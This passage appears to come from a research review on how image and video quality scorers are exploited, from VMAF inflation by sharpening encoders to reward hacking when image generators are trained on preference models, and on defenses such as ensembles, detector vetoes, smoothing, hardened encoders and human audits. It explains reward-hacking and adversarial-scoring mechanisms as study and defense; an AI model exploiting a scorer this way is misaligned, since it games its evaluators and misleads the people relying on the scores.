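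Taylor and colleagues go further and say that the predictor reflects the taste of one man. Schuhmann chose the components, but most of the scores came from tens of millions of contest votes. The preference for scenes and people may come from the contest photographs, from CLIP, or from the small network on top of it. The first explanation would be easy to test by retraining the predictor without the contest photographs and scoring the same artworks again, since all three datasets are public.

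### How VMAF came to reward sharpening

VMAF (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion) compares each frame of a compressed video with the original and scores it from 0 to 100. *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020), written by a Netflix engineer, explains why some edits raise that score. VMAF first computes several features with fixed formulas. A regression trained on viewers' ratings then combines the features into a single score.

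One family of features, visual information fidelity (VIF), estimates how much of the original's information reaches the viewer. For a single patch of the frame, the formula amounts to

VIF = log(1 + g² × S / (D + N)) / log(1 + S / N)

Here S is the strength of the original signal, N is the noise in human vision, D is the noise that processing added, and g is the change in contrast. Compression blurs detail, which normally keeps both g and VIF below 1. But if someone multiplies the contrast by 1.5 without adding noise, VIF for a patch whose signal is ten times as strong as the noise in vision becomes log(23.5) / log(11), or about 1.32, so by this formula the altered patch carries 32% more information than the original.

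The other main feature, the detail loss metric, compares fine detail in the two frames. It normally doesn't count detail beyond what the original has, but its designers made an exception for contrast enhancement. When horizontal and vertical detail grow in the same proportion, the metric classifies the change as contrast enhancement and counts the extra detail in full.

Crediting enhancement was reasonable, because moderate sharpening can please viewers. But Netflix designed VMAF for professionally made films and shows damaged by compression and scaling, so the regression had little opportunity to learn when sharpening becomes excessive.

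Streaming Learning Center's *VMAF is Hackable* credits researchers at Moscow State University with discovering that simple contrast adjustments raised the VMAF score. Li later measured the effect on one frame of a standard test clip. The table gives scores before the software caps them at 100, along with scores from Netflix's repaired version, VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain").

| Frame compared with the original | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
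|---|---|---|
| The original itself | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast spread by histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed by the AV1 encoder libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed by libaom in its VMAF mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

### An encoder mode built around the score

In 2020 Google added a mode called "tune=vmaf" to libaom, the reference encoder for the AV1 video format. The mode processes each frame before compression to raise its VMAF score. In Li's test, the compressed frame scored 7.4 points above a perfect copy of the original. The gain came from the detail loss metric, which rose from 0.993 to 1.038, while VIF at the finest scale fell from 0.798 to 0.705.

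Google documented the mode, and Li treats it with respect in the memo, since an encoder that sharpens well might serve viewers better. The mode does harm when someone uses VMAF to compare codecs, the methods for compressing video, because a codec gains almost ten points with it switched on. Fora Soft covers this history in *VMAF explained* and in a companion guide for engineers. In the guide, it warns that ten points is enough to make someone pick the wrong codec.

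Li gave both encodes the same quality setting but did not report their file sizes. If the sharpened version took more data, part of its advantage came from the extra data.

The VMAF mode's encode leads the other by 9.7 points under VMAF but trails it by 5.7 under NEG. NEG is a version of the same metric, and Li's memo includes no viewer ratings of the enhanced frames. Li states that VMAF overestimates quality when developers overuse enhancement, which is plausible for a frame scoring 144. The encoder's processing is milder, and only viewers comparing the two encodes at equal file size could decide which version is right.

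StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation* describes a later mode in another AV1 encoder that applies sharpening and related steps to raise VMAF scores without running the metric. Once engineers know which changes raise a scorer's output, they can turn the exploit into a fixed procedure, much as an attacker can reuse a universal perturbation.

### What "no enhancement gain" repairs and gives up

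NEG caps the contrast factor g at 1 and stops the detail loss metric from crediting more detail than the original contains. Developers can set looser caps. Li tested NEG on two datasets of compressed or rescaled video and found that its correlation with viewers' ratings stayed essentially the same, while scores typically dropped by 1 to 3 points.

That test shows that the repair does little harm in VMAF's original job, but it cannot show that NEG agrees with viewers about sharpened video, because neither dataset was made to test sharpening. NEG also goes further than removing the bonus for sharpening and scores a sharpened frame 12 points below the original. If viewers like the sharper picture, that score is too low.

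Netflix accepts this drawback where the goal is to measure compression alone. The original version is still useful for crediting enhancement, but its score can't distinguish tasteful sharpening from oversharpening. NEG also blocks only the kind of exploit its designers knew about. Training an image codec directly on the NEG score can still exploit it, as one would expect from the theory of gradient-based optimization.

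For six years, users had to turn NEG on themselves. Bampis, Li and colleagues announced a new version of the metric in *VMAF v1* (June 2026). NEG is now on by default, according to thenote.app's summary of the announcement, also titled *VMAF v1*.

The new version also fixes a fault unrelated to sharpening. One question Li (2019) lists for the metric in *VMAF* is whether an episode at a low data rate looks better in high definition with some blockiness or in standard definition. The old version tended to favor the higher resolution, even when the compression damage could annoy viewers. Its detail loss metric came from a two-part measure, and Bampis and colleagues restored the part that Netflix had left out, which penalizes added defects.

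### The "AI look"

The best-known claim that a scorer shaped released generators comes from Krea, an image-generator company. In 2025 Krea and Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, released FLUX.1 Krea, which Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents as overcoming the oversaturated "AI look". In an explanation quoted in *The Rise of Opinionated Models*, Krea's team said it had found LAION's predictor highly biased toward women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. The team argued that developers who use the predictor to select training pictures pass these biases on to their generators.

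The quoted passage gives no measurements, and independent evidence supports only part of it. The caption audit supports the claim about women. Xu's edits are evidence against the claim about soft textures, since blurring photographs of faces lowered the predictor's scores. However, Xu blurred the whole picture, so the predictor may still give higher scores to a sharp face against a blurred background. Xu's lightness edits can't settle the claim about bright images.

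*The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) also compares FLUX.1 Krea with an OpenAI generator on three scenes. For each scene, Claude, a language model, described a photograph, and both generators drew a picture from the description. The author cites the blurred background in OpenAI's portrait of a bearded man as a typical sign of the AI look, but the generator was following the prompt, since Claude's description had asked for "a soft bokeh effect", meaning a background blur.

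Krea blames soft textures on both the data filter and training on the averaged preferences of people with different tastes. Suppose one person rates a fashion photograph 9 and a minimalist drawing 3, and another does the reverse. If both rate a bland compromise 6.5, it beats the other two pictures, which average 6, though it is nobody's favorite. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of Krea's announcement, lists softened textures among the results of such mixing.

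A third possible cause is AI-generated pictures in the training data. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes the company's next generator and reports that even a small share of such pictures biases the results. The team removed them with its own classifiers. It used aesthetic and quality scores only to discard extremely poor images, never to show the generator more of the high-scoring ones. As an example of a filter's bias, the report describes a quality model that rejects deliberate motion blur.

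Krea 2 reached the top ten of Artificial Analysis's text-to-image leaderboard, so a model trained with such light filtering can be competitive. But Lee and colleagues also changed the captions, architecture and training stages. Krea also markets its models on their distinctive look, which gives it a reason to blame other developers' filters.

Other evidence concerns preference training. Guo and colleagues tested generators from four families on prompts that asked for low-quality or negative imagery. The generators aligned with aesthetic preferences often produced conventionally beautiful pictures anyway. This matches how the scorers ranked such pictures, and the training runs described earlier show that a generator can learn a scorer's preferences. This evidence does not show how much LAION's filter contributed.

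### Rankings that depend on the scorer

A biased scorer can also mislead researchers who never train on it. A data poisoning study by Ding and colleagues, cited by Taylor and colleagues, measured a generator's aesthetics by the share of its pictures that LAION's predictor scored above 6.5. By roughly this standard, a generator that reproduced Cortès's WikiArt pictures would get 97%, and one that reproduced Picasso's would get 0.1%. Researchers using this measure could easily mistake a change of style for damage.

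The reversal between VMAF and NEG is the clearest documented case of a ranking that depends on how a scorer treats one feature. For image generators, the simulated leaderboard of faces shows that bias can greatly distort a ranking, but no comparable audit has measured how far it moved a real leaderboard.

### Finding the cause in a finished system

Unlike laboratory attacks, deployment can show that people act on a scorer's faults. Google's engineers built an encoding mode to optimize VMAF's score, and Netflix had to change the metric. Researchers fine-tuned generators on a scorer-filtered set of pictures that nearly excluded whole kinds of art.

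Tracing a fault from a scorer to a finished generator is much harder, because the filter, captions, synthetic pictures and preference training all affect the same model. Developers also disclose less than they used to. Stability AI said it trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION's data, but it describes the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only as "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data".

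An experimenter could isolate the filter's effect by training two copies of a generator on equally large samples of LAION-Aesthetics, one containing only images scored 6.5 or higher and the other chosen at random. If the first generator drew more women, blurrier backgrounds and brighter scenes from the same prompts, that would directly support Krea's claim about the filter. Giving both generators the same preference training would then show whether the filter's effect persists.

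## Whether ensembles and hardened scorers prevent exploits

Developers can defend a score by combining several scorers, so that one may detect an exploit that another misses, or by hardening a single scorer, so that small changes to an image affect its score less.

### When a second scorer helps

In the earlier example of picking the best of 100 images, quality and error both had a standard deviation of 1, and the chosen picture was 1.77 units better than average. Averaging n such scorers changes the variance of the error to

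error variance = c + (1 − c) / n

where c is the correlation between any two scorers' errors. Two scorers with unrelated errors (c = 0) have an error variance of 0.5, which raises the expected gain to 2.05 units. At c = 0.8, the second scorer raises it only to 1.82. Even an unlimited number of scorers with c = 0.5 would do no better than two independent ones.

An optimizer searches for images that a scorer overrates rather than sampling ordinary ones, so an ensemble's protection depends on whether its scorers overrate the same images. In a hypothetical example, scorer A gives higher scores to vividly colored images, scorer B gives lower scores to gloomy ones, and both give higher scores to images with attractive faces.

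| Picture | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain but sound | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Oversaturated | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Gloomy, as requested | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Attractive face with a warped eye | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Averaging the scores halves A's bonus for saturation, but the oversaturated picture still ranks above the plain one. Taking the lowest score prevents this, but it also ranks the gloomy picture below the plain one. Neither rule detects the warped eye.

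Real scorers share many errors. All five preference models, for example, favored attractive faces. Even scorers with different base models can share an error, as HPSv2 and ImageReward did when both pushed image generators toward White faces. Other errors differ between scorers. PickScore and ImageReward reacted to blurred faces in opposite ways, so averaging their scores would cancel some of the effect.

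An ensemble also can't use information that none of its members has. Combining HPSv2 with an object detector left duplicated limbs in the pictures, so Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward.

Averaging gives limited protection against adversarial perturbations, because the average is also a scorer with a gradient. In the linear example with 150,528 pixel values, if two scorers have unrelated weights of +a or −a, their weights agree on about half the values, so the best perturbation raises the average by about 75,264 × aε. That is half as much as a perturbation could raise a single scorer's score, but still 274 times the typical effect of random noise on the average.

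### Averaged rankings for inpainting

*Follow-Your-Preference++* tested an ensemble of nine scorers by using it to train two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, which fill in masked parts of pictures. For each masked picture, the model produced 16 candidates, and each scorer ranked them. The ensemble averaged each candidate's nine ranks, so the scorers' different scales did not matter. The candidates with the best and worst average ranks formed a training pair, and the model learned to favor the first over the second. Other runs used pairs chosen by a single scorer.

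GPT-4 then rated the finished pictures for brightness, richness of composition and vividness of color.

| Model | Pairs chosen by | Brightness | Composition | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
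| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The ensemble always fell between HPSv2 and PickScore, so averaging reduced the biases. For BrushNet, however, it was only 18% to 26% of the way from HPSv2 to PickScore.

The training data may explain why the biases didn't cancel more fully. GPT-4 rated 1,000 pairs from each scorer's dataset. In HPSv2's data, it rated the preferred pictures higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points on brightness, 3.6 on composition and 4.1 on color. In PickScore's data, the gaps were 0.01, 0.2 and −0.2. PickScore's annotators therefore seem to have been nearly indifferent to these features, and averaging a biased scorer with one that lacks the bias reduces it but doesn't cancel it.

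When all runs used the same settings, GPT-4 never rated the ensemble best overall. On the BrushBench test set, BrushNet did best with PickScore (82.7, against 82.2 for the ensemble and 79.9 for HPSv2), and FLUX.1 Fill did best with HPSv2 (84.7, against 84.6 for the ensemble and 84.2 for PickScore). HPSv2 pushes BrushNet's already vivid pictures too far, while FLUX.1 Fill makes plain pictures and benefits from the same push. A developer who doesn't know which scorer suits a generator can use the ensemble and come close to the best choice.

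The ensemble also held up better with more training. In the conference version of *Follow-Your-Preference++*, the researchers added candidates and training steps to models trained on HPSv2's pairs. The models' scores from four public scorers kept rising while their GPT-4 ratings fell sharply, which suggests that the four scorers share some of HPSv2's biases. The ensemble's GPT-4 ratings did not collapse in this way.

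GPT-4 agreed with volunteers on 86% of 500 pairs, compared with 82% for HPSv2, so it is a fairly good substitute for human raters here. In a blind test, 30 volunteers also preferred the ensemble-trained models to other inpainting models. The volunteers did not compare the ensemble with a single scorer, so the evidence that the ensemble is better than a single scorer comes from GPT-4's ratings.

### The calibrated ensemble

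The extended version, from June 2026, concludes that the plain ensemble was still open to reward hacking. It proposes a calibrated ensemble, which gives each candidate the share of its rivals that it beats, averaged over the scorers:

calibrated score = average over scorers of (rivals beaten / 15)

This contains the same information as the average rank. The two methods differ in how training uses it. The original method records only which candidate won, and its loss keeps rewarding a wider margin between the two. The calibrated method sets a target for that margin. If the better candidate beats 80% of its rivals on average and the worse one 20%, the target is 0.6, and training penalizes the model for exceeding it.

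GPT-4's ratings rose from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 88.5 for FLUX.1 Fill. BrushNet's gain is smaller than the variation between GPT-4's repeated ratings. Dropping VQAScore, a weak member, from the plain ensemble raised FLUX.1 Fill's rating slightly more, to 89.0.

The researchers also found that calibration amplified biases common to the scorers. They countered this by giving more weight to CLIPScore and Perception Encoder, another image-text model. Neither was trained on human choices between images, so they are less likely to share the annotators' tastes. But choosing such weights requires knowing which biases the scorers share.

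### Arena's preference model and checklists

An ensemble can also combine scorers that measure different things. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Arena, the company behind the LMArena leaderboard, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Their main generator was the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2-dev.

They first trained a preference model on about 5 million leaderboard votes, using the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B as its base. To make it less sensitive to low-level changes, they randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of its training images by up to 5% and added faint noise. They ran each experiment with this model and again with PickScore.

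Two checklists supplied other rewards. For the first, a language model turned each of 10,000 prompts into an average of 18 yes/no questions about the requested content, such as whether a logo is round. Qwen3.6-27B answered them for every generated picture, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers. The second checklist tested whether the picture was free of things the user would not want, such as extra objects in a minimalist design. It applied only when the prompt left little room for additions, because a user who asks for an Impressionist landscape may welcome a woman on a country road.

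Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained generator with the original on 1,000 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-5.4 repeated the comparisons as a check. A win rate of 0.5 means no overall improvement in the judge's comparisons.

| Training reward | Gemini: Arena's model | Gemini: PickScore | GPT-5.4: Arena's model | GPT-5.4: PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
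| Preference and requested content | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| Both checklists | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
| Both checklists, detectors as added reward | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.473 | 0.411 |
| Both checklists, detectors as vetoes | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Merged model | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |

Training on preference alone brought no reliable improvement. The preference score kept rising, but the generator increasingly left out requested content. This happened even when the reward was Arena's model, which was trained on five million votes and built on a modern base model. Gemini rated the resulting pictures at least as attractive as the original generator's, so training had favored looks at the expense of matching the prompt.

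Training on the first checklist alone did even worse, with a win rate of 0.366 when Gemini judged, because the pictures lost detail and style. Training on the checklist together with either preference model beat the original generator, which is good evidence for combining scorers with different weaknesses. An older recipe combining PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore reached only 0.290. All three scorers build on CLIP, so the result fits the argument about shared errors, but the recipe also trained in five stages and added object and text checks in two of them, which may also have contributed.

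The checklists are costly. Each update uses 1,152 pictures, which means answering up to about 21,000 questions about content alone.

### Detectors as vetoes

Ban and colleagues then audited 205 failures of the best generator trained with both checklists and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested and replaced requested styles with cinematic photorealism. For example, a prompt for a storybook illustration in the manner of Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph.

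They built a detector for each. The first uses Qwen3.6-27B to check whether a picture contains garbled or needlessly repeated text. The second uses the same model to compare the new picture side by side with the original generator's version and pick the more photorealistic one. The second detector runs only when the prompt calls for a style other than photorealism.

The detectors can enter training as a veto on the preference score, which is rescaled so that the batch average is zero:

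adjusted score = preference score if no detector objects, otherwise the lower of the preference score and 0

A flagged picture with a score of 1.5 drops to 0, while one with a score of −0.8 stays at −0.8. Passing the detectors does not raise a picture's score. Adding the detector results as another reward would instead reward the generator for every picture that passes. The generator could then raise its reward by making pictures that pass the detectors but are otherwise poor.

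The veto did much better than the added reward in all four comparisons. With Arena's preference model, the win rates under Gemini were 0.635 for the veto and 0.526 for the added reward. The veto's win rate fell to 0.559 without the check for whether a detector applied to the prompt.

But the detectors did not raise the overall win rate above the 0.642 achieved with the two checklists alone. They changed which prompts the generator handled well. The generator clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts without detectors and on 234 with them, and only 92 of those prompts were the same. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins with detectors and 3% without them. The detectors seem to have helped with the problem they targeted but caused losses elsewhere. Counting garbled text and style drift before and after training would test them more directly.

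Arena's preference model, both checklists and both detectors rely on Qwen3.6-27B, so a fault that this model can't detect could pass all of them. Training tests the detectors to some extent, because the generator can learn to evade them while they are running. But Ban and colleagues ran 150 updates and reported the best of five saved versions, so their results don't show what exploits would emerge with much longer training.

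### Merging two generators

The final step averaged the weight changes from the run without detectors and the run with vetoes. This merged model had the highest win rate under Gemini with both preference models. It won 56% of the comparisons on prompts where only the first generator had clearly lost, and 40% on those where only the second had.

Ban and colleagues attribute the gain to the different strengths of the two generators. As a control, they averaged two saved versions from a single run, which gave 0.644 with Arena's preference model and 0.561 with PickScore, below the merged model's 0.660 and 0.626.

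Merging could also work partly by undoing some of the training, the remedy that Clark and colleagues found most effective. If two sets of weight changes are equally large but unrelated, their average is only 71% as large as either one. Averaging two versions from the same run does not rule out this explanation, because their weight changes are similar and so shrink little when averaged. Scaling down the first generator's changes to the merged model's size would test it.

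### Two AI judges and human votes

The two judges disagree about which preference model works better. Gemini rated the generators trained with Arena's model higher at every stage, while GPT-5.4 rated those trained with PickScore higher in three of the four successful versions with checklists or merging. They also disagreed about the preference-only generators. In Gemini's comparisons, those trained with Arena's model tied and those trained with PickScore lost. In GPT-5.4's, those trained with Arena's model clearly lost and those trained with PickScore roughly tied. A developer using only one judge could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which reward to use.

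In blind votes on the live leaderboard, combining rewards produced a real gain in human preference. The original FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133 Elo points, the generator trained with both checklists scored 1,190, and the merged model scored 1,202. With a 69-point lead, the merged model would win about 60% of votes against the original. The 12-point gap between the two trained versions is smaller than the uncertainty in the merged model's rating, which is about 13 points.

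Voters never saw images from the generator trained with vetoes alone or the one trained on preference alone, so their votes support the overall training method but don't isolate the detectors' effect. Arena's voters also supplied the preference model's training data. If they favor attractive faces, training would raise both the preference score and the leaderboard rating, and the votes would not reveal the bias.

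On a second generator, Ideogram-4, preference-only training with Arena's model had a win rate of 0.266 with Gemini as the judge. Adding both checklists raised it to 0.553. Training damaged the generator's lettering, so these runs needed an extra reward for correct text. Ideogram-4's rating in human votes rose from 1,204 to 1,224.

Every result comes from a single random seed. The published confidence intervals account for variation between prompts but not between training runs. The veto's advantage over the added reward is large and appears with both preference models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 0.642 and 0.635 could easily reverse in another run.

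### Disagreement as a warning signal

Instead of combining scores, a developer can use a second scorer to decide when to distrust the first. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, train a generator on one reward and watch two others, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. For each picture they compute

suspicion = share of the batch it beats on the training reward − average share it beats on the other two

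A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 35% on the other rewards has a suspicion score of 0.60. The method applies a KL penalty only to roughly the most suspicious 10% of pictures.

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One test rewarded the generator for rendering text accurately in the picture. Without a penalty, the generator learned to render text well, but its pictures were noisy and had blurred backgrounds. The table shows scores after 600 training steps.

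| Training | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 8.11 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 22.45 | 0.90 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.92 | 9.75 |

GARDO kept nearly all the gain in text accuracy without the drop in the other scores. The ImageReward column is weak evidence because the method used that scorer to choose which pictures to penalize. PickScore and HPSv3 were not used in training, so they are a fairer test, though they may share biases with the scorers that were. For their evaluation, He and colleagues rely on automatic scores and sample pictures.

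The protection was weaker when the reward was GenEval, the check for requested objects. GARDO matched the unpenalized generator's accuracy of 0.95, but its HPSv3 score fell to 9.27. The unpenalized generator scored 6.73. In a longer run on the text reward, the HPSv3 score also fell, from 9.75 at 600 steps to 9.51 at 1,400.

One reason may be that GARDO resets the reference for its penalty from the original generator to the current one at least every 100 steps. This lets training continue to improve the reward, but the penalty then limits how fast the generator drifts, but not how far. GARDO also increases the reward for good pictures that differ from others in their group, so the whole result can't be attributed to the suspicion measure.

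The extra scorers take little compute to run. He and colleagues also tried adding them directly to the reward, each with a weight of 0.1, but text accuracy then improved much more slowly. As in Ban and colleagues' result, a second scorer helped more as a restraint than as another target.

The warning works only if the exploit raises the training reward without also raising the other scores. Text accuracy doesn't measure beauty, so when it is the reward, the LAION predictor and ImageReward can easily expose a noisy picture. When the reward is a preference model, an attractive face would raise both its score and ImageReward's, leaving little disagreement. He et al. did report good results on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward, but they did not test an attacker who deliberately raises all three scores at once.

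### Smoothing the reward

A developer can also make the scorer's gradient harder to exploit. If a picture's score falls steeply when its pixels change slightly, the high score may depend on a fragile pattern. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, therefore train on the worst score nearby:

smoothed score = lowest score of any image within a small distance of the picture

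RSA-FT moves the picture one step against the scorer's gradient and scores the result. It also moves the generator's weights one step against the gradient, so that a picture must still score well after a slight change to the generator. Neither step retrains the scorer.

To support this, they tracked Stable Diffusion 1.5 during training on HPSv2. The more steeply scores fell near the generated pictures, the lower the pictures' PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward score (−0.67). The measurements come from successive points in training, so anything else that changed over time could have produced the same correlations.

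Smoothing had a large effect on training in some cases. With AlignProp, a method that trains the generator with the scorer's gradient, the average HPSv2.1 score on one test set rose from 23.57 to 24.93 while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21, a typical warning sign of reward hacking. With smoothing, HPSv2.1 rose to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. Because HPSv2.1 rose far more than it did without smoothing, smoothing may help partly by making training more effective and not only by blocking exploits.

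On Stable Diffusion 3, little of the benefit remained. On the same test set, PickScore averaged 22.40 for the original generator, 22.33 after training with DRTune and 22.41 after adding smoothing. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare pictures. The participants preferred those from RSA-FT, but Kim and Sim say the study was too small for a firm conclusion. RSA-FT has to generate a picture and compute a gradient again at each step, which should roughly double the computation needed for training.

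Smoothing is a poor defense against visible exploits, because an oversaturated picture stays oversaturated after a tiny change, and every nearby image gets the same undeserved bonus. The neighborhood that worked best was also extremely small. By the printed formula, its total distance of 0.01 is spread over the whole image, so the average pixel value changes by far less than one brightness level. RSA-FT was not tested against an attacker who optimizes the smoothed score directly at the pixel level, and the smoothed score can have exploits of its own.

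### Encoders trained against attacks

The most thorough test of hardening concerns CLIP's image encoder. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compare ordinary encoders with ones trained on attacked images. One training method, FARE, minimizes

loss = largest value of ‖original encoder(image) − new encoder(image + perturbation)‖²

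over perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel value. The training procedure repeatedly searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from the original vector of the clean image, then adjusts the encoder to bring it back.

They tested the encoders on NIGHTS, a set of human judgments about which of two pictures looks more like a third. The encoder picks the picture whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the third picture's embedding, and random guessing would be right half the time. With a medium-sized CLIP model, the ordinary encoder agreed with people 85.1% of the time on clean pictures and 0% under attack. The FARE encoder agreed 91.1% of the time on clean pictures and 71.8% under attack.

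The attacker had full access to the hardened encoder and took 100 gradient steps against it, so this test covers an attacker who knows the defense. Hardening also improved accuracy on clean pictures, which is unusual, since Croce and colleagues note that such training normally lowers it. Protection was much weaker on BAPPS, another similarity test, where the same encoder's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 20.3% under attack.

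Judging similarity is a different task from rating beauty or preference, but developers could build on this result. FARE keeps the new encoder's vectors close to the original's, so a developer could use the new encoder in an existing aesthetic predictor without retraining the layers on top. Repeating the ten-step attack on the predictor with each encoder would show how much protection carries over. Yang and Zhou's work is also somewhat encouraging, because raising the scores of hardened CLIP models took changes that put more of the target into the picture.

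FARE cannot fix biases in the original vectors, because its encoder reproduces those vectors for ordinary images. If the original predictor scores paintings of street scenes higher than sculpture, the hardened one probably will too.

### Cleaning the image before scoring

Purification compresses, shrinks or denoises an image before it is scored, to destroy adversarial patterns. It works with any scorer because it leaves the scorer unchanged, and it takes little compute if the processing is simple. Antsiferova and colleagues' preliminary finding that compression weakens attacks suggests that purification has some benefit.

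Purification also changes images that nobody attacked. Shrinking can hide small defects, and a denoiser may repair an artifact that should have lowered the score. Judging by Xu's edits, purifying by blurring would even raise PickScore on photographs of faces. A developer therefore has to check that scores for purified images still match human judgments of ordinary pictures.

As with resizing, an attacker who knows about purification can include it when computing the gradient. If the purifier has no gradient, the attacker can substitute a similar operation that has one, or search using only the scores. Tests that use attacks made for the unprotected scorer therefore tend to overstate the protection. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024) compares purification with other defenses for quality metrics and includes attacks adapted to them, but preference models still need the same test.

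Purification has a similar problem during training. A generator rewarded on the purified score learns only from changes that survive purification, so it may stop producing faint pixel patterns. But saturated color, attractive faces and extra limbs easily survive compression, so purification doesn't reduce the reward for them.

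## Whether human audits and calibration detect exploits

Most checks of a scorer measure how often it agrees with people on ordinary images. Average agreement can be high even when the scorer makes many errors that an optimizer can exploit. Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, compared several scorers' rankings of image generators with a human ranking. HPSv3's rank correlation with people was 0.94. The LAION predictor, which doesn't read the prompts, reached 0.76, but it favored the flawed picture more than half the time in Hong and colleagues' artifact test.

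Rare errors barely affect average accuracy. The scorer in the earlier example mistakenly gives one image in 1,000 an enormous score. A test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two such images, and misjudging both pairs would lower the scorer's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. An auditor who inspects images at random would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 images would pick such an image 63% of the time.

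### What a random audit costs

An audit is more informative if it samples the pictures that optimization produced. Suppose a developer has trained a generator on a score and wants to know whether its pictures got worse. Raters see one picture from the trained generator and one from the original, both made for the same prompt, and choose the better one. If quality hasn't changed, the trained generator wins 50% of the time. To detect a fall of δ in that win rate, the audit needs about

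n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / δ²

comparisons. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall (80% power). For a fall from 50% to 45%, δ is 0.05 and n is 784. For a fall to 48%, n is 4,900. A developer who wants to check ten saved versions of the generator for the larger fall needs 7,840 comparisons.

The formula assumes independent comparisons, but votes on the same pair are usually correlated. If three people rate each pair and the correlation between any two of their votes is 0.5, the three votes count as 1.5 independent votes. The audit then needs about 523 pairs and 1,568 votes.

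Exploits that affect only some prompts are harder to find. If the trained generator loses every comparison on prompts involving hands, and these make up 5% of all prompts, its overall win rate falls only from 50% to 47.5%. Detecting that drop takes 3,136 comparisons. Ten comparisons on each of 20 kinds of prompt, 200 in all, would reveal the same problem, because ten straight losses happen by chance only once in 1,024 times. This works only if the developer thinks to make hands a separate category.

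### Showing people where scorers disagree

Scorers can help choose which images people look at. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, point out that no test set can cover the space of images. Even showing every combination of light and dark pixels once would take 2^N images for N pixels. They therefore have a computer construct the images on which two scorers disagree most.

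The computer starts from a distorted image and changes it to maximize scorer B's score while keeping scorer A's score fixed. It then makes a second version that minimizes B's score, again without changing A's. If people see a clear difference in quality between the two versions, A was wrong to score them equally. Swapping the scorers' roles tests B.

Wang and Simoncelli tested mean squared error and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, both of which compare a picture with its original. Five observers, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs made from ten photographs at ten noise levels. At low noise levels, the observers could only guess. At higher levels, they could tell apart pairs with equal squared error much more easily than pairs with equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better measure.

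A visible difference that the scorer missed is strong evidence against it, but finding no difference is much weaker evidence in its favor, because the optimizer may have stopped before reaching the most extreme images.

These constructed images can also look very unnatural. In *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, Ma, Duanmu and colleagues (2020) instead searched a collection of 99,624 existing images, made up of 4,744 photographs and copies damaged by compression, blur or noise. They scored every image with 16 quality metrics. For each metric, they sorted the images into six levels by score. Within each level, they found the two images that a rival metric scored furthest apart. With 16 metrics, 15 rivals each and six levels, this gave 1,440 pairs out of about five billion possible ones.

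For each pair of images, 31 people marked which one looked better and how strongly they preferred it. A metric did well if people saw the differences it predicted and saw little difference between images it had scored equally. MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales, came first. Metrics trained on human ratings generally did poorly, though they had excelled on small test collections.

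The larger collection probably explains more of that change than the method does. On a small collection of 896 images, the new method and ordinary prediction error ranked the metrics almost identically (correlations of 0.95 and 0.94 for the method's two measures). The method's rankings on the small and large collections matched less closely (0.62 and 0.73).

Ma, Duanmu and colleagues also compared four models that score the beauty of photographs, using a pool of more than 170,000 photographs. The comparison took only 36 pairs and about ten minutes of each participant's time. In one pair, a model had scored the two photographs about equally, but most participants found one more beautiful. Wang and Ma used counterexamples of this kind to improve a no-reference metric in *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2020).

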